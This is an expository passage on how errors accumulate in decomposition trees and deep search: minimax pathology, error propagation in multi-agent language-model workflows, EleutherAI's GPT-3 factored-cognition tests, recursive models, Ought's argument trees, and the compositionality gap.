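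Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, found the effect in a game that Judea Pearl had devised for another purpose. The board is a grid of random ones and zeros. One player cuts it in half vertically and discards one half, then the other does the same horizontally, and they alternate until one square remains, which decides the winner. The program scores a position by counting the ones left on the board. Nau calculated how often it would pick the right move in positions where one move wins and the other loses. With 14 moves left to play, the program was right 60.1% of the time when it looked one move ahead and 50.1% of the time, barely better than chance, when it looked 12 ahead. It always chose correctly only when it looked 13 moves ahead, close enough to the end for the scores to determine the winner.

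The count of ones becomes much more reliable near the end of the game. With three moves left, a program that looks one move ahead is right 94.7% of the time. The deeper search chooses worse even though it uses these better evaluations, so poor scoring near the end of the game can't explain this result.

Sensitivity helps to explain why. In a simple model, each score is a verdict of "won" or "lost" for the player about to move, and mistakes are independent. Both successors of a lost position are good for the opponent, and a mistake about either one overturns the verdict. A won position has exactly one winning move about 76% of the time in this game, and then only a mistake about that move overturns the verdict. If both moves win, no single mistake does. Over two levels, a small error rate is therefore multiplied by about 2 × 0.76 = 1.5. To offset this, the evaluations' error rate would have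 to fall by a third for every two extra moves of search. Over much of Pearl's game, it falls far more slowly. A program that looks one move ahead chooses wrongly 40% of the time with 14 moves left, and still 30% of the time with nine.

Chess programs, by contrast, had become strong by searching as deeply as they could. Nau suspected that the difference came from how similar neighbouring positions are. In Pearl's game, the values of two sibling positions are independent, whereas in chess a strong position usually leads to other strong positions. To test this, Nau filled the board differently to make siblings more alike, but kept the same moves, winning rule and scoring. In simulations of this version with 14 moves left, the share of correct choices rose from 87.7% at a search depth of one to 98.1% at a depth of twelve.

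Similarity between siblings may not fully explain why real games avoid minimax pathology. According to Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko, Pearl accepted that similarity can remove the problem but partly disagreed with the conclusions that Nau and others drew from it. Real games can also end early, and a program that reaches a finished game can score it without error. *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* cites analytic work in which the pathology disappears once each position has a high enough chance of ending the game. Lustrek, Gams and Bratko (2005), in *Why Minimax Works*, argue that the tree needs no special feature if errors become less likely in deeper searches. Nau's results for Pearl's game suggest that errors must become less likely fast enough to outweigh their growth on the way up the tree.

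Looking further ahead can still make decisions worse. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) found situations where it did so in two chess endgames, in a modified version of the board game kalah, and in the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle for one player.

### Measured responses in language-model workflows

The sensitivities so far come from assumed merge rules. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured something close to sensitivity in systems of language-model agents. They built six workflows: a sequence, a vote among parallel agents, a debate, a hierarchy, a loop with feedback and a mesh. The agents ran on three open Qwen models, with 9, 14 and 122 billion parameters. Most experiments used HotpotQA, whose questions each require facts from several Wikipedia articles.

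The researchers ran each question with and without a planted error, such as a changed name or date. When they gave the error to a single agent, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points, averaged over the six workflows. When they put the same error into the input that the agents shared, it fell by 16 to 27 points. If only one agent receives the error, the others still have the original text and can contradict that agent's answer, but an error in the shared input reaches every agent and leaves few unaffected branches to offset it.

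Greater ability gave little protection. The largest model was the most accurate on clean questions, yet its workflows lost 21 to 33 points when the error was in the shared input. The loss also depended on the workflow. With the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in the mesh but only from 34% to 28% in the feedback loop. That smaller loss is less reassuring than it looks, because the feedback loop got only about a third of its questions right to begin with and so had few correct answers to lose.

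Yu and colleagues then tried to predict the effect on the whole system from measurements of single agents, with a method they call REPA. For each agent, they estimated how strongly a change upstream alters the text the agent receives and how strongly a change in that text alters what the agent writes. A language model scored the changes on four scales, for factual mistakes, invented content, departures from the source and irrelevance. Each response is a grid of numbers because a factual mistake can enter an agent and come out as an irrelevant remark. REPA multiplies the grids along each path through the workflow and adds the results. The bound that Chen and colleagues proved uses the same kind of sum, but REPA replaces the constant *S* with measured responses, so it gives an estimate rather than a guarantee.

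On questions kept out of the fitting, the rank correlation between REPA's predicted effects and the measured effects across experimental conditions was between 0.83 and 0.85 for the three models, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly. The best alternative, a regression straight from the planted error to the final output, scored between 0.36 and 0.58. REPA had a much smaller advantage in predicting the size of an effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions were off by an average of 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the regression. Over ten sets of questions on different topics, REPA's rank correlation averaged 0.81 but ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

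A related calculation helps locate a fault by subtracting the damage an agent inherited from the damage visible in its output. When the researchers disabled one agent, this method identified it 77% of the time, compared with 43% for picking agents by the change in their own output. In a separate repair test, restoring the original instructions of one agent chosen this way raised accuracy from about 17% to 31%, close to the intact system's 32%. However, the method needs a fault-free run of the same question for comparison, which a developer facing an unfamiliar failure may not have. The researchers also found that giving retrieved documents to a single agent chosen with REPA raised accuracy by an average of 19 points over a system without retrieval, while increasing the amount of text processed by 16%.

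All of this evidence comes from one family of models in six fixed workflows, and the benchmark sets aside only 30 test questions per topic. Language models did the scoring, and for the prediction results the scoring model was also given a label describing the planted error and told not to treat it as evidence. Its scores measure how much a text changed, not whether the answer became wrong. A strong predicted response therefore marks a place where an error is likely to spread far, but it doesn't give the probability that the final answer will be wrong.

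## How accuracy at the root changes with depth and breadth

Each extra level gives the nodes at the bottom easier questions, but also adds nodes that can fail and merges that can pass errors on. We can't tell from the arithmetic so far which effect is larger, because that depends on how much easier the questions become. Experiments that vary depth or breadth test this more directly.

### GPT-3 on nested sums and branching functions

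EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, ran an early test of factored cognition on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. One task used nested arithmetic problems such as 2 × (4 − 1 × (2 − 4)), which must be solved from the inside out. Depth set the minimum number of operations that had to be done in sequence. GPT-3 saw ten solved examples before each problem. In one condition, the examples showed every intermediate step and GPT-3 wrote out its own steps, while in the other, the examples showed only the answer.

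The other task used functions, where f is a plain formula, g adds multiples of two values of f, and h does the same with g. For each call, one GPT-3 query listed the values to find first, and another combined them. The functions therefore form a tree of breadth 2, while the nested sums form a chain.

| Depth | Nested sums, with steps | Nested sums, direct | Functions, as a tree | Functions, direct |
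|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 15% | 22.0% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 39% | 4% | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 17% | 2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Breaking problems into written steps was more accurate than answering directly at every depth. On nested sums, it gave about four times as many right answers at depth 1 and nearly eleven times as many at depth 3. Written steps also give a model more computation per problem, so EleutherAI padded the direct problems with blank spaces to the same length. The padding lowered accuracy slightly, which suggests that the gain came from the steps themselves.

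Accuracy still fell sharply, and faster with branching. Accuracy at depth 2 was 59% of its depth 1 level on nested sums, but only 26% on functions.

Even the nested sums got worse faster than a constant error rate would predict, since the next level left only 44%. Formatting was part of the reason, as the share of malformed solutions, mostly with unbalanced brackets, rose from 4.5% to 46%. Among the remaining solutions, at most 69%, 53% and 32% were right, and the decline still steepened. Each written step copies out the rest of the expression, so a longer expression makes every step harder. Zhao found a similar effect of length in much newer models.

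EleutherAI also tested GPT-3 on multiple-choice word problems with five options, where it had to work out which calculations to do. It scored between 21% and 22% with or without worked examples, and guessing would have scored 20%.

### Do the branching figures fit the product rule?

EleutherAI didn't define depth 1 for the functions. It probably means f alone, since there are three depths and three functions. If so, depth 1 involves no split, and its figures only compare results with and without written working. The product rule can be tested whatever depth 1 means, because each function calls the one below it twice.

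If the two calls succeed independently, both are right with probability 0.22² = 4.8% at depth 2. At depth 3, using the observed accuracy of 5.7% at depth 2, the probability is 0.057² = 0.3%. These are upper limits on the predicted accuracy, because the split and the merge must also succeed. If splits never failed and merges were right 22% of the time, like the answers at depth 1, the predictions would drop to 1.1% and 0.07%. GPT-3 did better than all of these predictions, with 5.7% accuracy at depth 2 and 0.9% at depth 3.

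Chance could explain some of the excess. The published figures are consistent with a test of 1,000 questions per depth. In a test of that size, getting 57 right answers instead of the expected 48 would not be unusual, but getting nine instead of the expected three is harder to attribute to chance.

Repeated questions could explain more. In one printed example, h calls g(x + 2) twice, so a model that always answers the same question the same way needs only one success for both calls. The numbers added to x in the printed examples all lie between −3 and 3. If EleutherAI drew them at random from that range, one function in seven would repeat a call. The upper limits would then rise to 7.3% and 1.1%, each above the corresponding observed figure.

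The functions also differ in difficulty, and both calls go to the same function. If GPT-3 evaluated half of all functions correctly 40% of the time and the other half 4% of the time, its average accuracy would still be 22%, but both calls would be right 8.1% of the time. The product rule is too pessimistic in general because errors cluster in this way.

Finally, a merge could ignore a wrong subanswer and recompute the value, because the function definitions remained available. One of the printed examples states that f(5) = 5 but then calculates with 44, the correct value. GPT-3 could rarely find such values without written steps (its direct accuracy was 2.8%), so examples like this probably taught it to disregard its inputs more than to correct them.

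Repeated calls and uneven difficulty seem the most likely causes, although telling them apart would require the individual answers. The excess is also small in absolute terms, since a system that is right 0.9% of the time instead of 0.3% is still useless.

### Where the collapse has moved

Newer models no longer fail at depths 1 to 3 as GPT-3 did. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), seven models from 2024 and 2025, including the small Llama 3 8B, solved every nested expression up to depth 4. Most collapsed by depth 7, but Qwen3 235B still scored 67% there before falling to 17% at depth 8. These scores are close to 2/3 and 1/6, which suggests that each depth had only a handful of problems.

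Some reported collapses in accuracy come from the test itself. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 44% on logic problems of depth 5 with an unfamiliar operator when its replies were cut off at 256 tokens, and 100% when the limit was raised to 2,048. EleutherAI also stopped GPT-3 at 256 tokens, but GPT-3's worked sums are short enough to fit, so the limit probably didn't cause the collapse there.

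Tests on newer models have to go much deeper to find a decline. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) used logic tasks with depths from 4 to 32. GPT-4o's accuracy was close to chance by depth 8, and DeepSeek-V3.1's by depth 20. Models that reason at length before answering stayed accurate at greater depths, though all six got worse. In *Certify What You Plant* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash made no mistakes on problems with up to 20 necessary steps, while the accuracy of other models fell with depth. "Necessary" matters here because the same researchers found that a benchmark problem's stated depth can differ from the depth of its shortest proof.

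Yes-or-no questions can hide part of the decline in accuracy. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tests whether GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and other models can tell if a statement follows from given facts and rules. Accuracy fell more sharply with depth when the statement did follow. The models tended to answer "no", so a model that couldn't find long proofs was still marked correct when no proof existed.

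Splitting still helps when a task is too deep for a model to do in a single pass. The closest thing to a modern rerun of EleutherAI's test is in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026). They gave eight open-weight models nested tool calls, in which the result of one call is an input to the next. At depth 8, the models got between 1% and 15% right in a single pass, and between 43% and 99% when each model call handled one level. If the eight steps are independent, 43% and 99% correspond to per-step accuracies of about 90% and 99.9%, so a modest difference at each step can explain most of the spread between models.

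### Depth, size and branching

Deeper problems are usually larger too, so it is hard to tell whether depth or size causes a decline in accuracy. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) reports informally that GPT-5 Instant could solve long, shallow sums but struggled with deeply nested ones that had fewer terms. *Certify What You Plant* offers firmer evidence that depth has an effect beyond size. On problems with fewer than 15 premises, accuracy was 58% when the proof took up to seven steps and 17% when it took 13 or more.

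Branching adds its own difficulty. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small Qwen model on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and then tested it on tasks that combine many operations. On chains, the training carried over only weakly. On a task whose branches split and later merge, the model's accuracy stayed nearly perfect on single operations but quickly fell to almost zero on the whole task. Training on whole tasks worked much better, though accuracy still dropped sharply as the problems grew.

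These models did everything in one running text, so at each merge they had to find results they had written much earlier, on other branches. A decomposition tree delivers those results straight to the merge, so it should avoid much of this difficulty if the messages arrive intact.

Breadth and depth can also partly replace one another. In *Tree of Problems* (2024), a model split problems into similar smaller ones and merged the results, and the number of leaves affected accuracy more than their arrangement did. A tree with four leaves found the common elements of two sets with 62% accuracy whether it had one four-way split or two levels of two-way splits. Trees with sixteen leaves scored 49% and 47% in the two arrangements.

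On a set of arithmetic problems, however, the same method scored 30.8% with one level of two-way splits and 57.2% with two, while ordinary step-by-step reasoning scored 34%. One level of splitting probably didn't make the questions easy enough to offset the errors added by the merge.

The evidence is mixed for trees of arguments about a claim. *ART* (2026) found that breadth worked better than depth, but it tested values of only up to two for each. Ought's claim trees did slightly better with more depth.

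### When more steps stop helping

*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) derives the best number of steps by treating reasoning as a series of choices. A model that answers at once chooses among *N* possible answers, while a model that takes *n* steps can reach the same *N* = *m*^*n* answers by choosing among only *m* options at each step.

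In their analysis, the error of one choice among *m* options grows like *m*^(2/*d*), where *d* is the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent features of the text relevant to the choice. More options raise the error in two ways, each contributing a factor of *m*^(1/*d*). Each option gets a smaller share of the training examples, and the options lie closer together, so the model has to switch between them more abruptly.

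Small errors add up over the steps, so the total error is proportional to *n* × *m*^(2/*d*). With 4,096 possible answers and *d* = 4, the trade-off looks like this:

| Steps | Options per step | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 64 |
| 2 | 64 | 16 |
| 3 | 16 | 12 |
| 4 | 8 | 11.3 |
| 6 | 4 | 12 |
| 12 | 2 | 17 |

Substituting *n* = ln *N*/ln *m* and setting the derivative with respect to *m* to zero gives the general minimum, which is at *e*^(*d*/2) options per step (about 7.4 in the example) and (2/*d*) ln *N* steps (about 4.2). Spreading the same choice over more steps reduces the error until the number of steps reaches this optimum, and increases it after that. In the example, twelve steps give a larger error than two.

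Nadgir and colleagues confirmed this pattern in small models trained on artificial tasks. They also prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3 to reason at different lengths on mathematics problems, and mostly found the lowest error at intermediate lengths. They found no clear optimum on the hardest competition problems, and they acknowledge that these tests don't prove one exists. The derivation also minimises an upper bound on the error, and it assumes that the model can tell which next steps are plausible.

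Their tree contains possible lines of reasoning, and the model follows only one path through it. Decomposition requires answering every branch, so the formula fits a chain, or the reasoning inside a single node, better than a whole tree. The same trade-off applies to a whole tree, but added depth creates more chances for error. With breadth 3 and every subanswer needed, another level roughly triples the number of nodes, so it improves accuracy at the root only if the average per-node error rate falls to less than about a third of what it was.

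### Recursive models and the price of another level

Deep trees still have a theoretical advantage. Yang and colleagues proved how much the "call" and "return" operations add to what a model can solve when its context holds only *S* tokens. Without calls, the whole working has to fit into those *S* tokens. With a fixed number of nested levels, the model can solve any problem that a computer could solve with memory proportional to *S*. A single context that repeatedly summarises itself can achieve at most the same. With unlimited nesting, the model can solve problems that take a number of steps exponential in *S*, because a subtask's working never takes up room in the parent's context.

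The number of nested levels may also have to be exponential in *S*, and the proofs assume that every call works correctly. With that many levels, any constant error rate would make a right answer almost impossible unless errors were repaired. The system that completed a million steps without error avoided this by answering each step several times.

In the experiments, recursion slowed the decline in accuracy but didn't stop it. The researchers trained identical small models on the four-by-four Go positions for the same number of updates and counted how often each reproduced a complete search. The recursive model did so 92% of the time, compared with 73% for the model that wrote one running text. On searches longer than those in training, the rates fell to 38.5% and 1%.

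A second experiment used logic puzzles in which the solver must decide whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions. The recursive model scored 98% on easy puzzles, 95% on medium ones and 64% on hard ones, where guessing gives 50%. Much larger models did worse, but the researchers trained the recursive model and only prompted the larger ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recursion. Unlike in the basic design, every subtask included the original puzzle, and the parent kept each subquestion next to its answer.

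*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) tested a second level of recursion with the software from *Recursive Language Models*. The table gives scores for finding one phrase in a long text and for answering questions that require nearly every entry in a text.

| Levels of recursion | Phrase, DeepSeek v3.2 | Phrase, Kimi K2 | Whole text, DeepSeek v3.2 | Whole text, Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
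| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 87% |
| 1 | 85% | 90% | 42% | 60% |
| 2 | 70% | 90% | 34% | 55% |

Wang concludes that deeper recursion makes models overthink. The evidence for the second level is weak, because each score comes from a single run of 20 questions, so the drop from 42% to 34% amounts to less than two questions. The 0% is also misleading. Wang reports that in an early run that scored zero, DeepSeek had found answers but hadn't given them in the required format. The slowdown is much clearer, as DeepSeek's average time to find a phrase rose from 3.6 seconds without recursion to 344.5 seconds with two levels.

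An extra level of recursion can make a model lose track of the question. In one failed test, DeepSeek had to find a made-up "magic number" in a text. With two levels of recursion, it replied with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are the magic numbers of nuclear physics.

### Expression trees passed between models

To measure such losses, Suau, Ferrando and colleagues (2026), in *The Communication Bottleneck*, had one model turn an arithmetic expression into a word problem without mathematical symbols, and another recover the expression from the words. Neither model had to calculate anything. The researchers tried all pairings of 16 models on 2,450 expressions with depths from 2 to 6. Some models did well when they read their own word problems:

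| Depth | GPT-5 | Gemini-3.1-Pro | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| 3 | 95% | 98% | 49% |
| 4 | 91% | 96% | 26% |
| 5 | 91% | 96% | 25% |
| 6 | 91% | 68% | 19% |

GPT-5 lost almost no accuracy between depths 4 and 6, so accuracy need not collapse with depth here either. Gemini's accuracy fell suddenly at depth 6, so extrapolating from shallower trees is risky. The figures for depth 2 come from only 15 expressions, and the deeper expressions also contain more operators.

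The kind of error also changed with depth. Over all pairings, lost or extra operators made up 46% of the errors at depth 2 and 74% at depth 6. When the recovered expression had the right shape, its numbers, variables and operators were rarely wrong. The models therefore mostly lost parts of the tree, and answering the remaining parts more carefully would not restore them.

At least 74% of the failures arose in the writing, meaning that none of the 16 models could recover the expression from the words. The expression's shape also mattered. For example, ((A + B) × C) − D is easy to describe in order, as a running total, but A − (B × (C + D)) is harder because the writer has to leave the subtraction unfinished while describing what to subtract.

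Ordinary language caused part of the loss. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B recovered 85% to 88% of the expressions from formal notation, but only 51% to 70% from word problems by the four best writers. Developers can therefore avoid some of these errors by passing subquestions as structured data. After training on about 3,600 examples with the same operators and tree shapes, each of ten open models also wrote clearer word problems than Gemini-3.1-Pro did without such training.

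## Wrong splits, wrong leaves and wrong merges

Faults in splits, leaves and merges need different remedies, and a check that catches one kind can miss the others completely.

### One wrong answer, three causes

Take again the service charge of 80 a month that makes flat B dearer than flat A. The couple could still conclude "Flat B, by 30 a month" because of:

- a wrong split, if nobody asks about a service charge
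- a wrong leaf, if they ask about it but someone writes down 0 instead of 80
- a wrong merge, if they write down 80 but whoever adds up the costs skips that line

Comparing each leaf with the bills reveals the wrong leaf, and redoing the addition reveals the wrong merge. Neither check reveals the wrong split, because every leaf matches its bill and the sum is correct. Checking the leaves more carefully would only make the couple more confident about choosing the wrong flat.

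A developer who knows the right answers can locate the fault by substitution. The developer first replaces every wrong leaf with the right answer and merges again. If the root is now right, the leaves were at fault. If it is still wrong, the developer gives the same subanswers to a merge that makes no mistakes. If that corrects the root, the original merge was at fault. If it doesn't, the split was at fault, because right answers to those subquestions aren't enough to answer the question above them. In ordinary use nobody has the right answers, so someone has to compare the subquestions with the original question and notice what is missing. That takes knowledge of the subject, and a couple who have never paid a service charge won't notice that the subquestions leave it out.

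A split can also lose a requirement that spans several subquestions, such as a budget that covers both the hotel and the train. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on the failures of AI agents and finds that success on the parts of a task doesn't reliably lead to success on the whole. In one example, a benchmark of multi-day travel plans with many constraints, GPT-4 met all the constraints only 0.6% of the time, though it met single constraints far more often. Later systems with stronger reasoning and external checking programs reached about 65%. A tree that gave each constraint to a separate node would face the same difficulty, although the benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of splits.

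A complete set of subquestions doesn't help if they can't be answered separately. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports this problem in an early Claude model that wrote subquestions, answered each in a fresh context and then combined the answers. Some subquestions made no sense without the original question, so the researchers added worked examples to their prompt to discourage this. On 1,200 multiple-choice questions, the method scored 81.8%, compared with 85.6% when the model wrote the same kind of subquestions and answers in one running text, and 86.0% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Separating the contexts lowered the score by about four percentage points, perhaps partly because some subquestions lacked information.

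The researchers accepted this cost because they wanted the written reasoning to show how the model actually reached its answer. When they inserted mistakes into the reasoning, the final answer changed 33.6% of the time with separate contexts and 9.6% of the time with ordinary reasoning. With separate contexts, the final answer depends more on the steps an overseer can read, but a wrong step is also more likely to make it wrong.

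### When a split pays

Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues give separate accuracies to the three kinds of work. In their formula, a question that the system splits into *w* subquestions has accuracy

*A*(question) = *split* × *merge* × *A*(subquestion 1) × … × *A*(subquestion *w*)

Here *split* is the chance of a correct split, and *merge* is the chance of a correct merge. If a subquestion is a leaf, its *A* is the chance that the direct answer is correct. Otherwise, the formula applies to it again, and so on down the tree. This is the product rule with a different error rate for each kind of step, and it has the same premises, that every subanswer matters and that nothing repairs a mistake.

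The researchers use the formula to derive two conditions that splitting must meet to beat a direct answer. Splitting and merging together must succeed more often than answering directly, and each subproblem must be easier than the whole. Both conditions follow because a product of probabilities can't exceed any of its factors. If a direct answer is right 80% of the time and splitting and merging together succeed only 75% of the time, the tree can't be right more than 75% of the time, even with perfect leaves.

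Meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee that splitting a question beats answering it directly. Suppose a direct answer is right 80% of the time, the split and the merge each succeed 99% of the time, and each of three leaves is right 90% of the time. The tree is right only 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.9³ = 71% of the time. To beat the direct answer, each leaf would have to be right more than 93.5% of the time. Some questions are better answered directly, such as certain planning tasks in which each step depends on the one before.

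The second condition is also too strict as the paper states it. The proof works for subproblems that the system answers directly. For a subproblem that the system splits further, the proof assumes that the further split doesn't help, but that is the point in question. A model might fail on a list of 90 words and just as badly on one of 45, yet handle lists of five well. The first split gains nothing by itself but is still worth making, because it leads to lists the model can handle. The condition should therefore compare the accuracy of the direct answer with each subproblem's accuracy after any further splitting.

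### Measured splits, leaves and merges

The researchers tested the system with Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, on lists of words. In one task, the model had to pick the letter at a given position in each word and join the letters. They ran 100 problems at each length and compared the tree with step-by-step methods that answered several times and chose the most consistent answer.

For the figures below, the prompts showed examples only from other tasks. The researchers scored each merge on how well it combined its inputs. The leaf counts are inferred from the number of model calls, and the product is the formula's result for trees of that size.

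| Words | Leaves | Split accuracy | Leaf accuracy | Merge accuracy | Product | Root accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 90% | 93% |
| 10 | 2 | 100% | 93% | 99% | 86% | 85% |
| 20 | 4 | 100% | 92% | 96% | 63% | 71% |
| 50 | 9 | 100% | 92% | 93% | 35% | 42% |
| 70 | 16 | 100% | 93% | 85% | 14% | 28% |
| 90 | 16 | 100% | 90% | 81% | 6% | 11% |

From 10 words up, leaf accuracy hardly changed, probably because the leaves stayed at about five words each. Merges got worse because they had to join longer strings. Leaf errors still lowered the product more than merge errors did. At 50 words, perfect leaves would raise the product from 35% to 75%, while perfect merges would raise it only to 47%. There are more leaves than merges, so a small error rate has a larger effect at the leaves.

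At most lengths, the tree did better than the product. All the leaves of one problem require the letter at the same position, so errors may cluster in problems where that position is harder. Merges could also have helped by correcting errors in their inputs.

The system did much better when given examples of the same task. Root accuracy stayed at 80% or more up to 70 words, then fell to 45% at 90 words, where leaf accuracy also fell, from 98% to 87%. Root accuracy was slightly higher at 70 words (84%) than at 50 (80%). The system made about 20 model calls per problem at 50 words and only nine at 70, so it probably stopped splitting earlier and had fewer chances to make a mistake.

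The tree began to beat the step-by-step methods somewhere between 20 and 50 words when given examples of the same task, and between 10 and 20 when given examples of other tasks. On the task of replacing words with their lengths and reversing the list, it began to do better between five and seven words. In all three cases, the direct methods were better on shorter lists. Even on the longer lists where it did better, the tree was unreliable, scoring 11% at 90 words.

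The near-perfect scores for splitting are the least informative results here, because cutting a list into pieces takes no judgment about what matters, and nothing gets lost as long as every word ends up in some piece. There is no such obvious way to split a question about which flat to rent or whether a drug is safe.

Splits sometimes failed on the reversal task, where a subproblem could arrive without its list. The researchers had told the model that it could fix mistakes while merging, and the merge prompt included the parent problem along with the subquestions and their answers. When a subanswer was plainly useless, the model sometimes ignored it and solved the parent problem from scratch. The paper shows an example of such a repair but doesn't count how often it worked. Since the model is then answering the parent problem directly, with some extra notes, this kind of repair should work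 best on short problems, where splitting was least necessary. At the root of a large tree, the model would be attempting the original problem, which was too hard to answer directly.

### Arguments about film reviews

Splits are harder to get right when the question is about what a text means. In January 2020, Ought published an experiment that tested whether people could judge an argument piece by piece without seeing the whole.

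An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes meant to undermine each step. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw a single step. Some saw a subclaim with its quotes and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the root claim and estimated how likely it was to be true if all the subclaims were.

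In the experiment, the judges who saw the root claim checked the split, because they had to decide whether the subclaims were enough. The couple who forgot the service charge had no such check.

Ought rejected a claim if any step in its tree failed. Several people judged each step, and Ought chose a percentile of their estimates, such as the median or one near the bottom, and a threshold. The step passed only if the estimate at that percentile exceeded the threshold.

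The analysis covered 49 trees and 2,722 judgments. Each tree had three versions. Judges saw only the root claim at depth 0 and the root claim with quotes at depth 1. At depth 2, the tree also had subclaims, with about four steps to judge. Ought chose the settings for each depth after seeing the data, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping at least 80% of the accepted claims true. The counts for depths 0 and 1 include two more trees.

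| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time, so the 55% accuracy at depth 0 is barely better. Judges did better when they saw evidence. The improvement from depth 1 to depth 2 is much less certain, because judges gave 33 correct verdicts out of 51 at depth 1 and 34 out of 49 at depth 2, and Ought doesn't claim a difference. Some judges at depth 2 also saw more text than those at depth 1.

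The results depended heavily on the settings. For depth 2, Ought compared three combinations:

| Estimate used for each step | Threshold | Accuracy | Accepted claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile | 29% | 67% | 90% |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 59% | 60% |
| Median | 75% | 55% | 60% |

The 1st percentile is practically the lowest estimate, so the best settings relied almost entirely on the most sceptical judge. This probably worked because most judges were too generous. The judges' average estimate was above 50% for most steps, including steps that supported false claims. They also disagreed widely about the same step, and a method that relies on the most extreme estimate in a small group may not do as well on new trees.

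To find out what went wrong, Ought used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. At these settings, the method accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones. Judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false acceptances, and the steps were too complex also in eight (a tree could have both problems).

One false claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's *political statement* had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film criticised Chinese communism, that its reception was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. This was a wrong split, because all the subclaims could be true and the root claim still false. The judges were supposed to notice this but didn't. The second expert couldn't point it out because the rules allowed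 only quotes as rebuttals, and a quote can't show that something is missing from the text.

Other false claims survived because the evidence against them was spread too thinly. One claim, that a film was about high-school activists, rested on quotes that called the characters "kids" and "brats". The full review showed that they were older (one had graduated from college, for instance), but no short quote made this clear. Each step looked sound by itself, so a judge could not easily have rejected any of them.

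By contrast, the main cause of the false rejections was mistakes by the people who wrote the claims and trees, which contributed substantially to eight of the 12. Some root claims were ambiguous, and some subclaims were more specific than the evidence allowed. In six cases, the evidence was too indirect to fit into a small tree, as when a review conveyed over several sentences that a film was good without saying so.

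One weak step is enough to reject a claim, so one such mistake can reject a true claim. Half of the true claims failed at these settings. With about four steps per tree, that is the expected result if each step of a sound argument independently passes about 85% of the time. A deeper tree would allow simpler steps, as Ought recommends, but the extra steps would have to be much more reliable to avoid rejecting even more true claims.

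These trees were also favourable cases in some ways, because Ought employees wrote both the claims and the arguments and had instructions to choose claims that suited a tree of depth 2.

### Right subanswers, wrong conclusion

A wrong merge is easiest to see when the subanswers are right. For language models, the best-known evidence is the *compositionality gap*, the share of questions that a model gets wrong although it can answer each part separately. A model may correctly place Mount Rainier National Park in the United States and name Washington, D.C., as the US capital, but fail to name the capital of the country where the park is. Press and colleagues documented the gap in 2022 by asking GPT-3 models questions that combine two facts.

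Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap in newer models on four tasks with 100 examples each. It fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest, but the last increase in size didn't reduce it. Models that reason in writing before they answer had smaller gaps than comparable models that answer at once. OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-R1 had one of 31%, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3.

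Models have also become better at combining facts without writing out their reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tests them on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death (86, so the answer is radon). Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions, while the older Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 31% and 7%. These figures are accuracies, while the earlier ones are gaps, so they can't be compared directly.

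Part of the gap may come from leaves rather than merges. A model that gets a fact right once may get it wrong when the wording changes. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted a failure only if the model got every fact right in several wordings and answered every subquestion correctly. The questions were about historical events. For example, the model had to put four inventions and battles in order.

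Three small open models recalled the facts about equally well, with 88% to 90% of their answers stable. But on questions that needed two facts, one model never failed, another failed 12% of the time and the third failed 47% of the time. On questions that needed six, every model tested failed at least two thirds of the time. In a review of 251 of these failures, 28% were scoring or format problems rather than real failures.

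Even with all the facts for a set of invented puzzles in the prompt, one of the models failed on 28 of the 36 puzzles whose parts it could answer, so retrieving facts from memory wasn't the main obstacle. (The paper gives the overall rate as 89%, but its breakdown comes to 78%.) Letting a model reason at length helped far more, fixing 70% to 75% of the failures in Qwen3-8B and lowering the failure rate at four to eight facts to between 19% and 29%.

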